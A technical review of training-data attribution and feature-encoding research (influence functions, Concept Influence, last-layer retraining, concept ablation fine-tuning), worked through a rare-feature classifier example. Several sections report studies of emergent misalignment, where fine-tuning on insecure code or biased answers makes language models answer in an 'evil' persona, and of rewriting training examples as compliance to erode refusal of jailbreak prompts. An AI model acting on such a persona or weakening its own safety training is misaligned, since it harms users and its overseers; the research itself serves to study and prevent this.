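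Their remedy is to replace the answer with a feature. Let $v$ be the feature's direction in one layer and $a(x)$ the layer's activations on input $x$. The behaviour becomes $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$, the strength of the feature on a test input, and the score becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

(The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. With the sign, a positive score means that counting $z$ more heavily would strengthen the feature.) For the revenge question, the most influential groups were now about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

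Concept Influence estimates the effect of training data on the representation, the first link in the causal chain, whereas an ordinary influence function estimates the effect of the data on behaviour. Neither score is a test of whether the representation mediates the effect on behaviour. Concept Influence also needs a direction $v$ to start from, and there is no burglary direction if the classifier does not encode burglary at all.

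Computing gradients for every training example is slow, so Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper scores in several steps. Suppose first that $H$ is the identity matrix, which ignores how firmly the rest of the data hold the weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the weights. The chain rule then gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^{\top} J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\, \nabla_a L(z)$$

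where $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient with respect to the activations. The product $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$ measures how far a weight update made for the training input carries over to the test input. Setting this product to the identity as well leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$.

The next step is a heuristic. It replaces the downhill direction $-\nabla_a L$ with the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and those on the response $y'$ that the model would have written itself:

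$$v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

This score is the projection difference. Without the term for the model's own response, it reduces to $v \cdot a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the Vector Filter. The Vector Filter measures only how strongly an example activates the feature, so it can give a high score to an example the model has nothing left to learn from.

They tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. They used four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Half the examples in each were bad and half were sound. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on each dataset, and another language model rated its answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" they were. They then ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones,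 and retrained.

Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the evil rating substantially in every dataset, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples often produced a worse model than training on all of them. In their summary, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 1% for the full insecure-code dataset and about 10% for the selected part. The scores that need little compute did well when the training examples resembled the test questions. They did worse on the arithmetic dataset, where the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the projection difference was the best method on two of the four datasets.

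Scoring 1,000 examples was much faster with the Vector Filter (57 seconds) and the projection difference (142 seconds) than with the influence function (1,161 seconds) or Concept Influence (1,170 seconds). The last two figures exclude the time needed for the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues also tested a real collection of human-written conversations, of which only about 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

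These results support using attribution to find common or moderately rare data that strengthen an unwanted trait. They provide less evidence about a feature missing from the training data. In the four test datasets, half of the examples carried the trait, whereas burglary occurs in twelve out of 100,000 requests.

### Why rare features are the hard case

An influence function predicts the effect of a tiny change to the training data. Adding or removing one example is a tiny change for a common feature but may not be for a rare one, and a regression with one weight shows how large the resulting error can become.

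Ridge regression fits a line while penalising large weights. Suppose there are $n$ identical examples with $x = y = 1$, and training chooses the weight $w$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\, n\,(1-w)^2 + \tfrac12\, w^2$$

The solution is $w = n/(n+1)$, so ten examples give a weight of 10/11, or 0.909. The curvature of the total loss is $n + 1 = 11$, and the gradient of one example's loss is $-(1-w) = -0.0909$. The influence function predicts that deleting one example will lower the weight by $0.0909/11 = 0.0083$. The weight actually falls by 0.0091, since nine examples give a weight of 0.9.

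The predicted drop for deleting all ten is ten times as large, or 0.083, but the weight actually falls by 0.909, to zero. Each deletion leaves fewer examples supporting the weight, so the next one lowers it more. The last deletion alone lowers it by 0.5, about 60 times the drop predicted for a single deletion.

| Change to the data | Predicted change in weight | True change in weight |
|---|---|---|
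| Add one example to ten | +0.0083 | +0.0076 |
| Delete one of ten | −0.0083 | −0.0091 |
| Delete all ten | −0.083 | −0.909 |
| Add the first example to none | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The estimate errs in the opposite direction when the first example is added. With no data, the weight is 0, the gradient is −1 and the curvature is only 1, from the penalty, so the predicted gain is 1.0. The true gain is 0.5, because the new example also adds curvature, which the calculation leaves out. Attribution can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of removing a feature altogether and overestimate the effect of introducing it, and these are the two changes that matter most for a claim about coverage.

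Damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature for numerical stability, creates a further bias against rare features. Kowal and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.001$. Suppose each occurrence of a feature adds one unit of curvature along a direction of its own, before averaging over the 100,000 requests. The 2,000 death threats then contribute an average curvature of 0.02, so damping lowers their scores by only about 5%. The twelve burglary requests contribute 0.00012, so damping lowers their scores by almost 90%. A ranking could therefore place burglary requests far down the list mainly because of damping.

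Estimating the curvature from a sample causes a similar problem. Kowal and colleagues used 5,000 training examples by default. A random sample of that size from the 100,000 requests would contain no burglary requests 54% of the time. An experimenter who cares about a rare feature should therefore deliberately include its examples in the sample, weighted to match their real frequency. They should also repeat the ranking with several values of $\lambda$.

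### Scoring examples that the dataset lacks

Attribution normally ranks the examples that a model trained on. If none of them concerns burglary, ranking them cannot show that burglary examples would have helped. The experimenter therefore has to write or collect candidate requests and score those. This is possible because $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ can be computed for any labelled example. Training on a candidate with a strongly negative influence on the burglary loss should reduce that loss. The projection scores take little compute and need only the base model, so, as Kowal and colleagues point out, they can help anticipate the effect of data before any fine-tuning. The experimenter could draw candidates from a larger collection or synthesise them to target missing SAE features, as in *Less is Enough*.

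But a low score doesn't prove that a candidate is useless, particularly if the model encodes the feature weakly. In the toy model, a network that stores a feature with a column of length $w$ outputs $w^2x$. For an example with $x = 1$, the output changes by $2w$ per unit of $w$, and the gradient of the squared error is $-4w(1-w^2)$. Ignoring the Hessian, the predicted effect of the example on the output is proportional to

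$$8w^2(1-w^2)$$

This is 1.5 when $w = 0.5$ but 0.0008 when $w = 0.01$. An example of the weakly encoded feature therefore scores almost 2,000 times lower, even though enough training on such examples could bring $w$ close to 1. First-order scores are higher for examples that improve existing features, and can miss examples that would build a new one. It is safer to fine-tune briefly on a small batch of candidates before scoring the rest, or to train on each batch and measure the result.

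*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tests how well their scores select new training data. In one task, each method was given a few sample questions from an exam and chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 to improve Llama 3.1 8B on that exam. One method, LESS, compares the gradient of each candidate example with the gradients of the sample questions. Another, RDS+, compares only the model's activations.

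| Exam | Random selection | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 60.2 | 60.0 | 62.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.6 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 65.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |

LESS was no better than choosing at random, while the simpler comparison of activations was slightly better on two exams. In a separate test on pretraining data, selection by gradients raised average accuracy from 49.83% to 50.26%, but a classifier that rated how educational each page was reached 50.63%. These exams test broad abilities that the models already had to some degree. None of the tasks tests whether attribution can find examples of a single missing feature. In that case, a useful candidate may stand out more clearly, but the first-order approximation is also least accurate.

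### Checking scores against retraining

A ranking can look sensible to a reader and still be wrong about what the model learned, so the scores need a comparison with real training runs. The standard measure is the linear datamodelling score. The experimenter trains many models on random subsets of the data and measures the behaviour of each. If $\tau_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$, the prediction for a subset $S$ is the sum

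$$g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$$

The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured behaviours. It is 1 if the method ranks all the subsets correctly and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. Jiao and colleagues note that computing the score takes hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for larger language models.

A method can get a perfect score and still misjudge the effect of removing a rare feature. In the ridge example, a subset with $k$ copies has a weight of $k/(k+1)$, and the prediction is proportional to $k$. Both increase with $k$, so their rank correlation is 1, but the method underestimates the effect of deleting all ten examples by a factor of 11. Random subsets also seldom remove a rare feature completely. If each subset contains half of the requests, only about one subset in 4,096 will omit all twelve burglary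 requests. A better check would be to build subsets with none, three, six and twelve burglary requests and compare the size of the predicted changes with the real ones.

*DATE-LM* instead uses tasks that require little or no retraining. One resembles the burglary problem because the target data make up less than 1% of the training set. Jiao and colleagues hid between 66 and 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method could find them, given a few other unsafe examples. They scored each method's ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. A random order scores below 0.01. With Llama 3.1 8B, LESS scored 0.627 and a plain comparison of activations scored 0.989.

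Both scores fell sharply, to 0.372 and 0.585, when the harmless data included polite refusals of harmful requests. The score for WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods had relied more on the subject and style of the requests than on what the responses taught. Similarly, a search for the training examples that cause errors on burglary could return harmless requests about locks and windows.

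But a method can be good at finding unsafe examples without being good at finding the ones that changed the model. Jiao and colleagues also deleted the 30 examples each method ranked highest, retrained three models, and measured how often they gave fully harmful answers to three kinds of prompts. LESS gave the lowest rate in all nine comparisons, even though other methods were often better at identifying unsafe data. In eight of the nine, the rate was lower than before the deletion.

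The results are noisy, however. On one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 40.7% of the time after training with the unsafe examples, 32.0% after training without any of them, and 22.7% after deletion guided by LESS, which left at least 67 of the 97 unsafe examples in the data. Removing some unsafe examples should not work better than removing all of them. The averages are over repeated answers from each trained model, not repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the effect.

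In a test using sentences that state known facts and the model Pythia-1B, searching by shared words placed 78% of the supporting training examples in the top 50, compared with 17% for LESS. But after retraining without the ten examples LESS ranked highest, the model got 37% of the facts right, compared with 49% when the deleted examples were chosen by shared words. A training example can therefore affect whether the model gets a fact right without stating that fact, like the indirect evidence in the grammar experiments.

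### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of acting on the same influence scores. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open language models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured how much each training example influenced the probability of suitable abstentions on 300 held-out questions. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the most positive scores and the 2.5% with the most negative. In separate runs, they deleted each group, counted it twice, or kept its questions and rewrote the responses to either abstain or answer. Every run started from the same base model and used the same order of examples, and matched random groups served as placebo controls.

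Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of deleting examples or counting them twice. These changes had weak, inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction. Other multipliers did not produce a steady relationship between the size of the change and its effect. Rewriting the selected examples moved abstention strongly in both directions, generally by more than rewriting random examples did.

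They repeated the experiment on refusal of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B. The following scores come from a set of harmful jailbreak prompts. Higher scores are safer, and the unaltered model scored 0.792. The influence-selected examples are those predicted to strengthen refusal.

| Change | Influence-selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Count twice | 0.779 | 0.793 |
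| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Counting the supposedly helpful examples twice lowered the score slightly, and deleting them did less harm than deleting random ones. Rewriting examples as refusals worked only for the selected ones, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Rewriting random examples as compliance did almost as much damage as rewriting selected ones, so choosing examples by influence score made little difference here. It made more difference on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 with selected examples and to 0.631 with random ones.

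The ridge regression shows why rewriting can be so much stronger. Deleting five of the ten examples lowers the weight only from 0.909 to 0.833, because the other five still have the same target. Counting five of them twice raises it only to 0.938. Changing the target of five examples from 1 to −1 makes the two halves cancel, and the weight falls to zero. Rewriting removes the old evidence and adds evidence against it, so its success does not show that the influence scores correctly predict what the original data did. The advantage over random examples does suggest that the scores identify questions relevant to the behaviour.

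Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly they activated a direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting the influence-selected ones, but rewriting them to encourage abstention had much less effect. Many of the original responses were probably abstentions already, which left little to improve. Similarly, the classifier could already handle well the burglary requests that activate the feature most strongly.

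Deleting training examples by influence did clearer damage in Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments than in Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. This may be because Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, whereas the models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned could already have learned to abstain during pretraining. But Konz and colleagues also trained from scratch and found no effect on their concept probes, so the stage of training can't be the whole explanation.

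### Tracing persona features to web documents

Attribution to the original pretraining data is harder still, because developers often keep that data private. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used an open collection of web pages instead. They began with SAE features that emergent misalignment strengthens, such as one in the language model Gemma 3 27B for requests to play an uncensored or evil assistant. Artificially activating this feature in a well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, so the feature can cause the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues selected 23 features that had such an effect in four open models, and looked for web pages that might have taught the models these features.

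For each feature, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million documents by the feature's average activation over all the tokens in each document. The highest-ranked pages described fictional villains, coercion and domination, or used mocking and sarcastic language. This method closely resembles the Vector Filter. The ranking shows which documents contain the feature, but not whether the model learned the feature from them or would have behaved differently without them. Vetter and colleagues therefore describe the attribution as correlational, and they do not know whether any of the four models trained on these pages.

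They then fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for a feature. The intended feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, although some of the increase might have come from training an assistant on web text of any kind.

Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not produce the expected misalignment. For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues filtered the documents, cleaned up the text without changing its meaning, and paired each document with a suitable question. The highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning on these pairs was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Random documents gave a similar pattern. Vetter and colleagues also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time and incoherent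 answers less than 10% of the time. Synthetic pairs inspired by random documents led to a misalignment rate of 3.96%.

The difference between 10.42% and 3.96% is the best evidence that the selected content matters, because the same process produced both sets of pairs. The failure of the human-written text shows that a document can activate a feature without changing behaviour. Either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text seems to matter too, but the experiment can't tell which, because the cleaned-up documents were still not natural answers. The experiment also doesn't show where the features came from, since the models already had them before fine-tuning. Finding out would require pretraining with and without the selected documents, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

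## Testing whether the representation carries the effect

A classifier that misses more death threats after retraining without them does not necessarily encode them weakly. The deleted requests would have trained every part of the network, including the last layer. Suppose this layer computes the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot a(x) + b$$

from the activations $a(x)$, and the classifier flags a request if the score is positive. Deletion could weaken the feature in $a(x)$, as the causal claim requires. It could also change the weights $w$, so that the last layer makes too little of a direction the network still has. Or it could change the constant $b$, which sets the default guess for a request with no telling features.

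Deleting training examples also changes the default guess. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 requests are harmful and the experimenter deletes 1,988 death threats. The odds that a training request is harmful fall from 10,000:90,000 to 8,012:90,000, which lowers the best constant by about $\ln(10{,}000/8{,}012) = 0.22$. The classifier's estimate for a borderline request then drops from 52% to 46%, so it misses a harmful request it would have caught, although the representation is the same. A placebo arm that deletes 1,988 other threats shifts the default guess equally, so comparing the two arms rules out this explanation. But deleting different data can't separate a change in $w$ from a change in $a(x)$, because the same examples train both.

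### Weak encoding without failure

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann controlled how often each feature was present and measured both encoding and performance. They trained small networks to output four independent yes-or-no features of a list of bits, each through its own output. Two features were easy because they could be read directly from the input, while the two hard ones required computing whether a group of four bits contained an odd number of ones. One easy and one hard feature were each present in 50% of the examples, and the other two in 10%. They measured encoding as the share of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations that a feature's value explained.

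Averaged over 32 networks, the rarer features explained less variance than common features of the same difficulty, but the networks reported all four features with perfect accuracy on new examples. The paper shows the variance shares for rare and common features only in a chart, but a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for easy and hard ones. In a network that had learned both perfectly, an easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and a hard one around 5%.

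Some of the gap between rare and common features is simple arithmetic. If a feature's presence shifts the activations by a vector $d$, and the feature is present in a fraction $p$ of the test inputs, the variance it contributes is

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert d \rVert^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. Each feature was as frequent in the test examples as in the training examples, so a rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as a common one even if the network shifted its activations equally far for both. Measuring both on a test set in which each appears in half the examples would remove this difference.

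Lampinen and colleagues suggest that frequent features explain more variance because the network receives more updates for them and learns them earlier. This agrees with the toy calculation in which learning time was proportional to $1/p$. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between hard and easy features but did not close it.

The experiment supports the link from rarity to weaker encoding, subject to the caveat about variance, but it also shows that weaker encoding need not cause failure. However, the rare features still appeared in about 3,300 of the 32,768 training examples, and the test inputs were not unusual, so a feature with only twelve examples could behave differently.

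Weak encoding may also do harm later, when a new layer is trained on a representation that contains several predictive features. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on already learned representations to predict a label that an easy and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. The same might happen with a common and a rare feature, but the researchers did not test that.

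### Not encoded, not used or outweighed

A network can fail on inputs that need a feature because it does not encode the feature, encodes it but does not use it, or uses it but gives more weight to another cue. Only the first explanation fits the causal chain.

Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a network encodes a feature. The probe needs an untrained network as a control, because in one of Lampinen and colleagues' networks a probe could detect the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before any training. A failed linear probe is inconclusive, because networks do not encode every feature as a direction. The lack of an SAE latent for the feature is even weaker evidence that the feature is absent, because Song and colleagues found that SAEs learn the rarest features unreliably.

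To test whether a network encodes a feature without using it properly, the experimenter can freeze the earlier layers and replace the last layer with a new one trained on a small balanced dataset. Any improvement must come from information that the frozen layers already supply. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this test to datasets with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in all but 240 of 4,795 training images. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group of inputs. The last column shows Group DRO for comparison, a method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group.

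| Dataset and task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxicity | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Replacing the last layer did about as well as training the whole network with Group DRO, so the representation from ordinary training was probably adequate. The comparison slightly favours the new last layer because it was trained on validation data that Group DRO used only for tuning.

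In a harsher version of Waterbirds, the background matched the bird in every training image. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 38.4%, but it was 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, almost the same as for a network trained with balanced backgrounds (94.7%). These networks had learned the birds' features and used them to classify images, but a conflicting background outweighed them.

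The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which could explain why they encoded birds so well. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and the image that determined the correct label below. When the top image always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. Training a new last layer still gave high accuracy when the bottom image was a digit or an item of clothing, so the networks had encoded the bottom image without using it. A new last layer did not give high accuracy when the bottom image was a car or a truck. But if the top image didn't match the label in just 1% of the training examples, the networks encoded even the cars and trucks well.

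These experiments make a combination rare, such as a waterbird on land, while the feature is present throughout the data. The result may not carry over to burglary, where the feature itself is rare. A new last layer could also learn to recognise burglary from a mixture of other features, such as tools, windows and night-time, so the experimenter should run the same test on a network that never trained on burglary requests. A higher score also doesn't prove that the new layer relies on the right feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data the method can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

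Sometimes most of the problem lies in the earlier layers. When shape and texture conflict, as in an image of a cat with elephant skin, a standard ImageNet network classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with altered textures, which raised this to 34.0%. Training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

### How a useful feature gets outweighed

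In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show that even linear classifiers can rely on a misleading cue when another feature predicts the label perfectly. In one test, the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the digits alone were enough to classify every training image. They added a background colour that agreed with the label more often than not in the training images, and reversed the agreement in the test images. Test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation increased.

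They trace such failures to two kinds of skew in the data, one statistical and one geometric. A small calculation illustrates the statistical kind. Let $u$ be the right feature's contribution to the score for the correct label, and $v$ the contribution of the cue. The cue agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the training examples and opposes it in the rest. With an exponential loss, training minimises

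$$L = p\,e^{-(u+v)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(u-v)}$$

For any value of $u$, the loss is lowest at

$$v = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the cue is right 95% of the time, $v$ is 1.47. If only 12 examples in 10,000 oppose the cue, $v$ is 3.36. The classifier gets an opposing example right only if $u$ exceeds $v$, and $u$ grows only with the logarithm of training time. The classifier therefore relies more on the cue when counterexamples are rarer. Both features are fixed inputs, so poor coverage causes failure here without changing the representation.

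The geometric skew persists however long training lasts. Training a linear classifier indefinitely leads to the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. Classifying thousands of varied images by shape alone can take larger weights than using the background for most of them and shape for the exceptions.

Removing the competing cue at test time shows whether it has outweighed the feature. For burglary, the experimenter could rewrite the polite requests in neutral wording. Together with a probe and a new last layer, this distinguishes the three possibilities:

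| State of the feature | Probe | Competing cue removed | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | Fails | Still fails | Still fails |
| Encoded but unused | Succeeds | Still fails | Recovers |
| Used but outweighed | Succeeds | Recovers | Recovers |

Real networks may be more complicated. Removing a cue can leave another one behind. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that when the top half of their paired images is blank, it looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. Competition between features can also affect how they are encoded. *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that an easy but weakly predictive feature can suppress a harder, more predictive one.

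### Restoring and suppressing a feature

A mediation test holds the training data fixed and changes the representation. The experimenter takes a normal network and a deprived one, which was trained without the death threats, and restores the feature's activation in the deprived network or suppresses it in the normal one.

Suppose both networks started from the same pretrained model and a check confirms that the direction $v$, of length 1, represents death threats in both. For each test request $x$, the experimenter reads how strongly the feature is active in the normal network and gives it the same strength in the deprived network:

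$$a'_{\text{dep}}(x) = a_{\text{dep}}(x) + \big[v \cdot a_{\text{norm}}(x) - v \cdot a_{\text{dep}}(x)\big]\,v$$

The rest of the deprived network then runs as usual. Suppression does the reverse, inserting the deprived network's value into the normal network.

In an invented example, half of the test requests are death threats and the other half are harmless remarks such as "my boss will kill me". Removing the death threats from training lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%. Restoring the feature raises it to 80%, which recovers two thirds of the loss. The remaining 10 points would be due to other effects of the deletion, such as changes to the last layer's weights and to other features.

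Suppression may give a different answer. Suppose it lowers the normal network's accuracy to 75%:

| | Feature as in deprived network | Feature as in normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of deprived network | 60% | 80% |
| Rest of normal network | 75% | 90% |

The feature is then worth 20 points in the deprived network, which is two thirds of the total effect, but only 15 in the normal one, which is half. Both figures are correct, because the feature's value depends on the rest of the network. There is therefore no single mediated share, and the experimenter should report both results.

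Calling the 20 points the mediated part requires several assumptions:

- The inserted values must be the ones the feature would have had if the data had been intact. If the experimenter instead switches the feature on for every request labelled as a threat, the intervention gives the network the answer.
- The intervention must change only this feature. If $v$ overlaps with the direction for violence in general, restoring $v$ also restores some of that.
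- The direction must capture the whole feature. If it captures only part, the 20 points may be an underestimate.
- The two networks must differ only because of the deleted data, which means using the same starting weights and repeating the comparison with several random seeds.
- The later layers of the deprived network must still be able to use the feature.

It is hard to be sure that a direction or a set of latents captures a whole feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a task in which a language model must supply the right name. The fifteen SAE latents that appeared to carry information about names explained 30.7% of the variance in the activations at the position studied, while the full SAE explained 99.7%. The remaining variance may or may not concern names. Restoring a few latents could therefore leave much of a feature missing, and restoring a latent that never fires on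 the relevant inputs would do nothing.

The assumption about later layers is most likely to fail when the deletion is complete, because the last layer may then have learned no weight for the feature's direction. In that case, restoring the feature would have no effect, even if its absence from the representation partly caused the drop in accuracy. To detect this, the experimenter can train one new last layer with the feature restored and another without it. If accuracy returns to 90% only when the feature is restored and the last layer is new, the deletion damaged both the representation and the original last layer, and dividing the 30 points between them makes little sense.

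Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a similar operation within a single network. They run the model on two inputs and replace part of the activations from one with the corresponding part from the other:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The rows of $Q$ are orthogonal directions, trained so that the swap changes the answer as expected. With one direction, this is the restoration formula above, except that both sets of activations come from the same network. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. If $Q$ has captured the result of one comparison, swapping that result should change the answer predictably.

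Huang and colleagues used such variables to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs, such as prices in lira instead of dollars. They took the variable's value from the unfamiliar input, inserted it into runs on familiar inputs and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it had on the unfamiliar one. Across five tasks, this raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The result supports a link between failing on unfamiliar inputs and failing to compute the relevant variable. Huang and colleagues did not vary the training data, so they did not test the effect of coverage.

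In a suppression experiment, the experimenter should choose the latent or direction for its match to the feature before measuring the effect of removing it, rather than pick whichever latents do the most damage when removed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in seven of ten models, the latents with the largest effects were less reproducible across seeds than the rest.

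### Removing a direction during training

Changing the representation in a finished network leaves the later layers as they were. Researchers can instead change the representation during training while keeping the data the same. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, does this to prevent a model from learning to rely on an unwanted concept. As *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* explains, the researcher first finds directions for the concept, either among SAE latents or among the main directions in which ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations. The researcher then restarts fine-tuning from the original model and removes these directions from the activations at every step, which also stops gradients from flowing through them. The finished model runs without any intervention.

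The developers tested the method on emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. It reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Removing directions that the developers had judged relevant worked better than removing random ones as a control. The method also produced less misalignment than training on fewer insecure examples when the resulting models wrote equally insecure code.

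In other tests, all the training data contained a misleading cue, such as a link between gender and profession when the task was to choose a grammatical pronoun. When the cue was reversed at test time, the method raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. The method failed on a task that mixed questions about subject–verb agreement with questions about pronouns, because the developers could not isolate features for such similar concepts.

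These experiments show that changing the representation can alter generalisation while the data stay fixed. However, they remove a concept the model already encodes well, whereas the coverage claim is about a concept it lacks. The finished model may also still encode the removed concept but not have learned to act on it. A closer test of coverage would train a classifier on all 2,000 death threats while removing the death-threat direction during both training and testing. The labels and the default guess would then be the same as in normal training. If the classifier failed about as often as one trained without the death threats, the missing direction would be a plausible cause. If it did not fail, the direction might be unnecessary, or the network might have encoded the feature another way.

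It's also unclear why concept ablation works. One commenter on the method objected that setting a direction to zero is arbitrary, because zero does not mean the concept is absent. If ordinary text had a value of −3 on a misalignment direction and misaligned text −1, setting both to zero would push the model towards misalignment. The data would then put less pressure on the model to learn misalignment, and the model might behave well once the ablation ended.

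The developers responded by testing the change in activations separately from the blocking of gradients. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it did not reduce misalignment at all, while blocking only the gradients recovered most of the effect. Later tests were consistent with the commenter's suspicion that the method had been steering one of the models towards misalignment. Removing a direction can therefore improve generalisation for different reasons in two models trained on the same task.

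### When steering works for another reason

Steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, is the easiest way to try to restore a missing feature. Suppose an experimenter adds $c\,v$, with $v$ now the burglary direction, to the activations on every request, just before the last layer. The new score is

$$w \cdot \big[a(x) + c\,v\big] + b = w \cdot a(x) + \big(b + c\,w \cdot v\big)$$

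Every score changes by the same amount, $c\,w \cdot v$, whether or not the request concerns burglary, so steering at this point is equivalent to changing the default guess. It might raise the share of harmful burglary requests that the classifier catches from 40% to 80%, but also raise the false alarm rate on harmless requests from 5% to 45%. The classifier would then flag more requests overall without getting any better at recognising burglary. If more layers follow the intervention, the effect can differ between requests, but a general push towards one answer is still possible.

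Steering can also succeed when no feature is missing. Lampinen and colleagues added and subtracted feature directions in a network that already reported both features perfectly. They could reverse its answer about one feature on every input without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature, which explained less of the variance, needed a smaller push. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to these directions, but it can't show that a network lacks a feature. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a strong intervention may override a subtler feature that the network normally relies on.

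If the burglary direction had been absent throughout training, the later layers would not have been trained to use it. A large improvement from steering would then suggest that the vector overlaps with something they do use, such as a direction for harm in general. The experimenter can check by adding the direction for an unrelated harmful subject at the same strength. If a tax-fraud direction corrects the model's response to as many burglary requests as the burglary direction does, the improvement is not specific to burglary.

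## A complete experiment and how its results would be read

To test the whole causal chain, an experiment would have to set how often a feature occurs, measure how well the network encodes it, measure the network's failures on held-out inputs where the feature is needed, and change the representation directly. A non-exhaustive search found no published study that does all four.

### The nearest studies

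Lampinen and colleagues come closest to the complete experiment. They set the frequency, measured the encoding and pushed activations along feature directions. But they wanted to compare representations behind equally good performance, so they generally trained their networks until accuracy on new examples passed 95% for every feature, which left no generalisation failure that weak encoding could explain.

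Rathi and Radford produced failures by filtering medicine out of real text, and they probed the resulting models, but they removed a whole domain and did not restore the missing representation. *Less is Enough* added data for missing features and reports a correlation of 0.95 between coverage and performance, but it does not measure the encoding.

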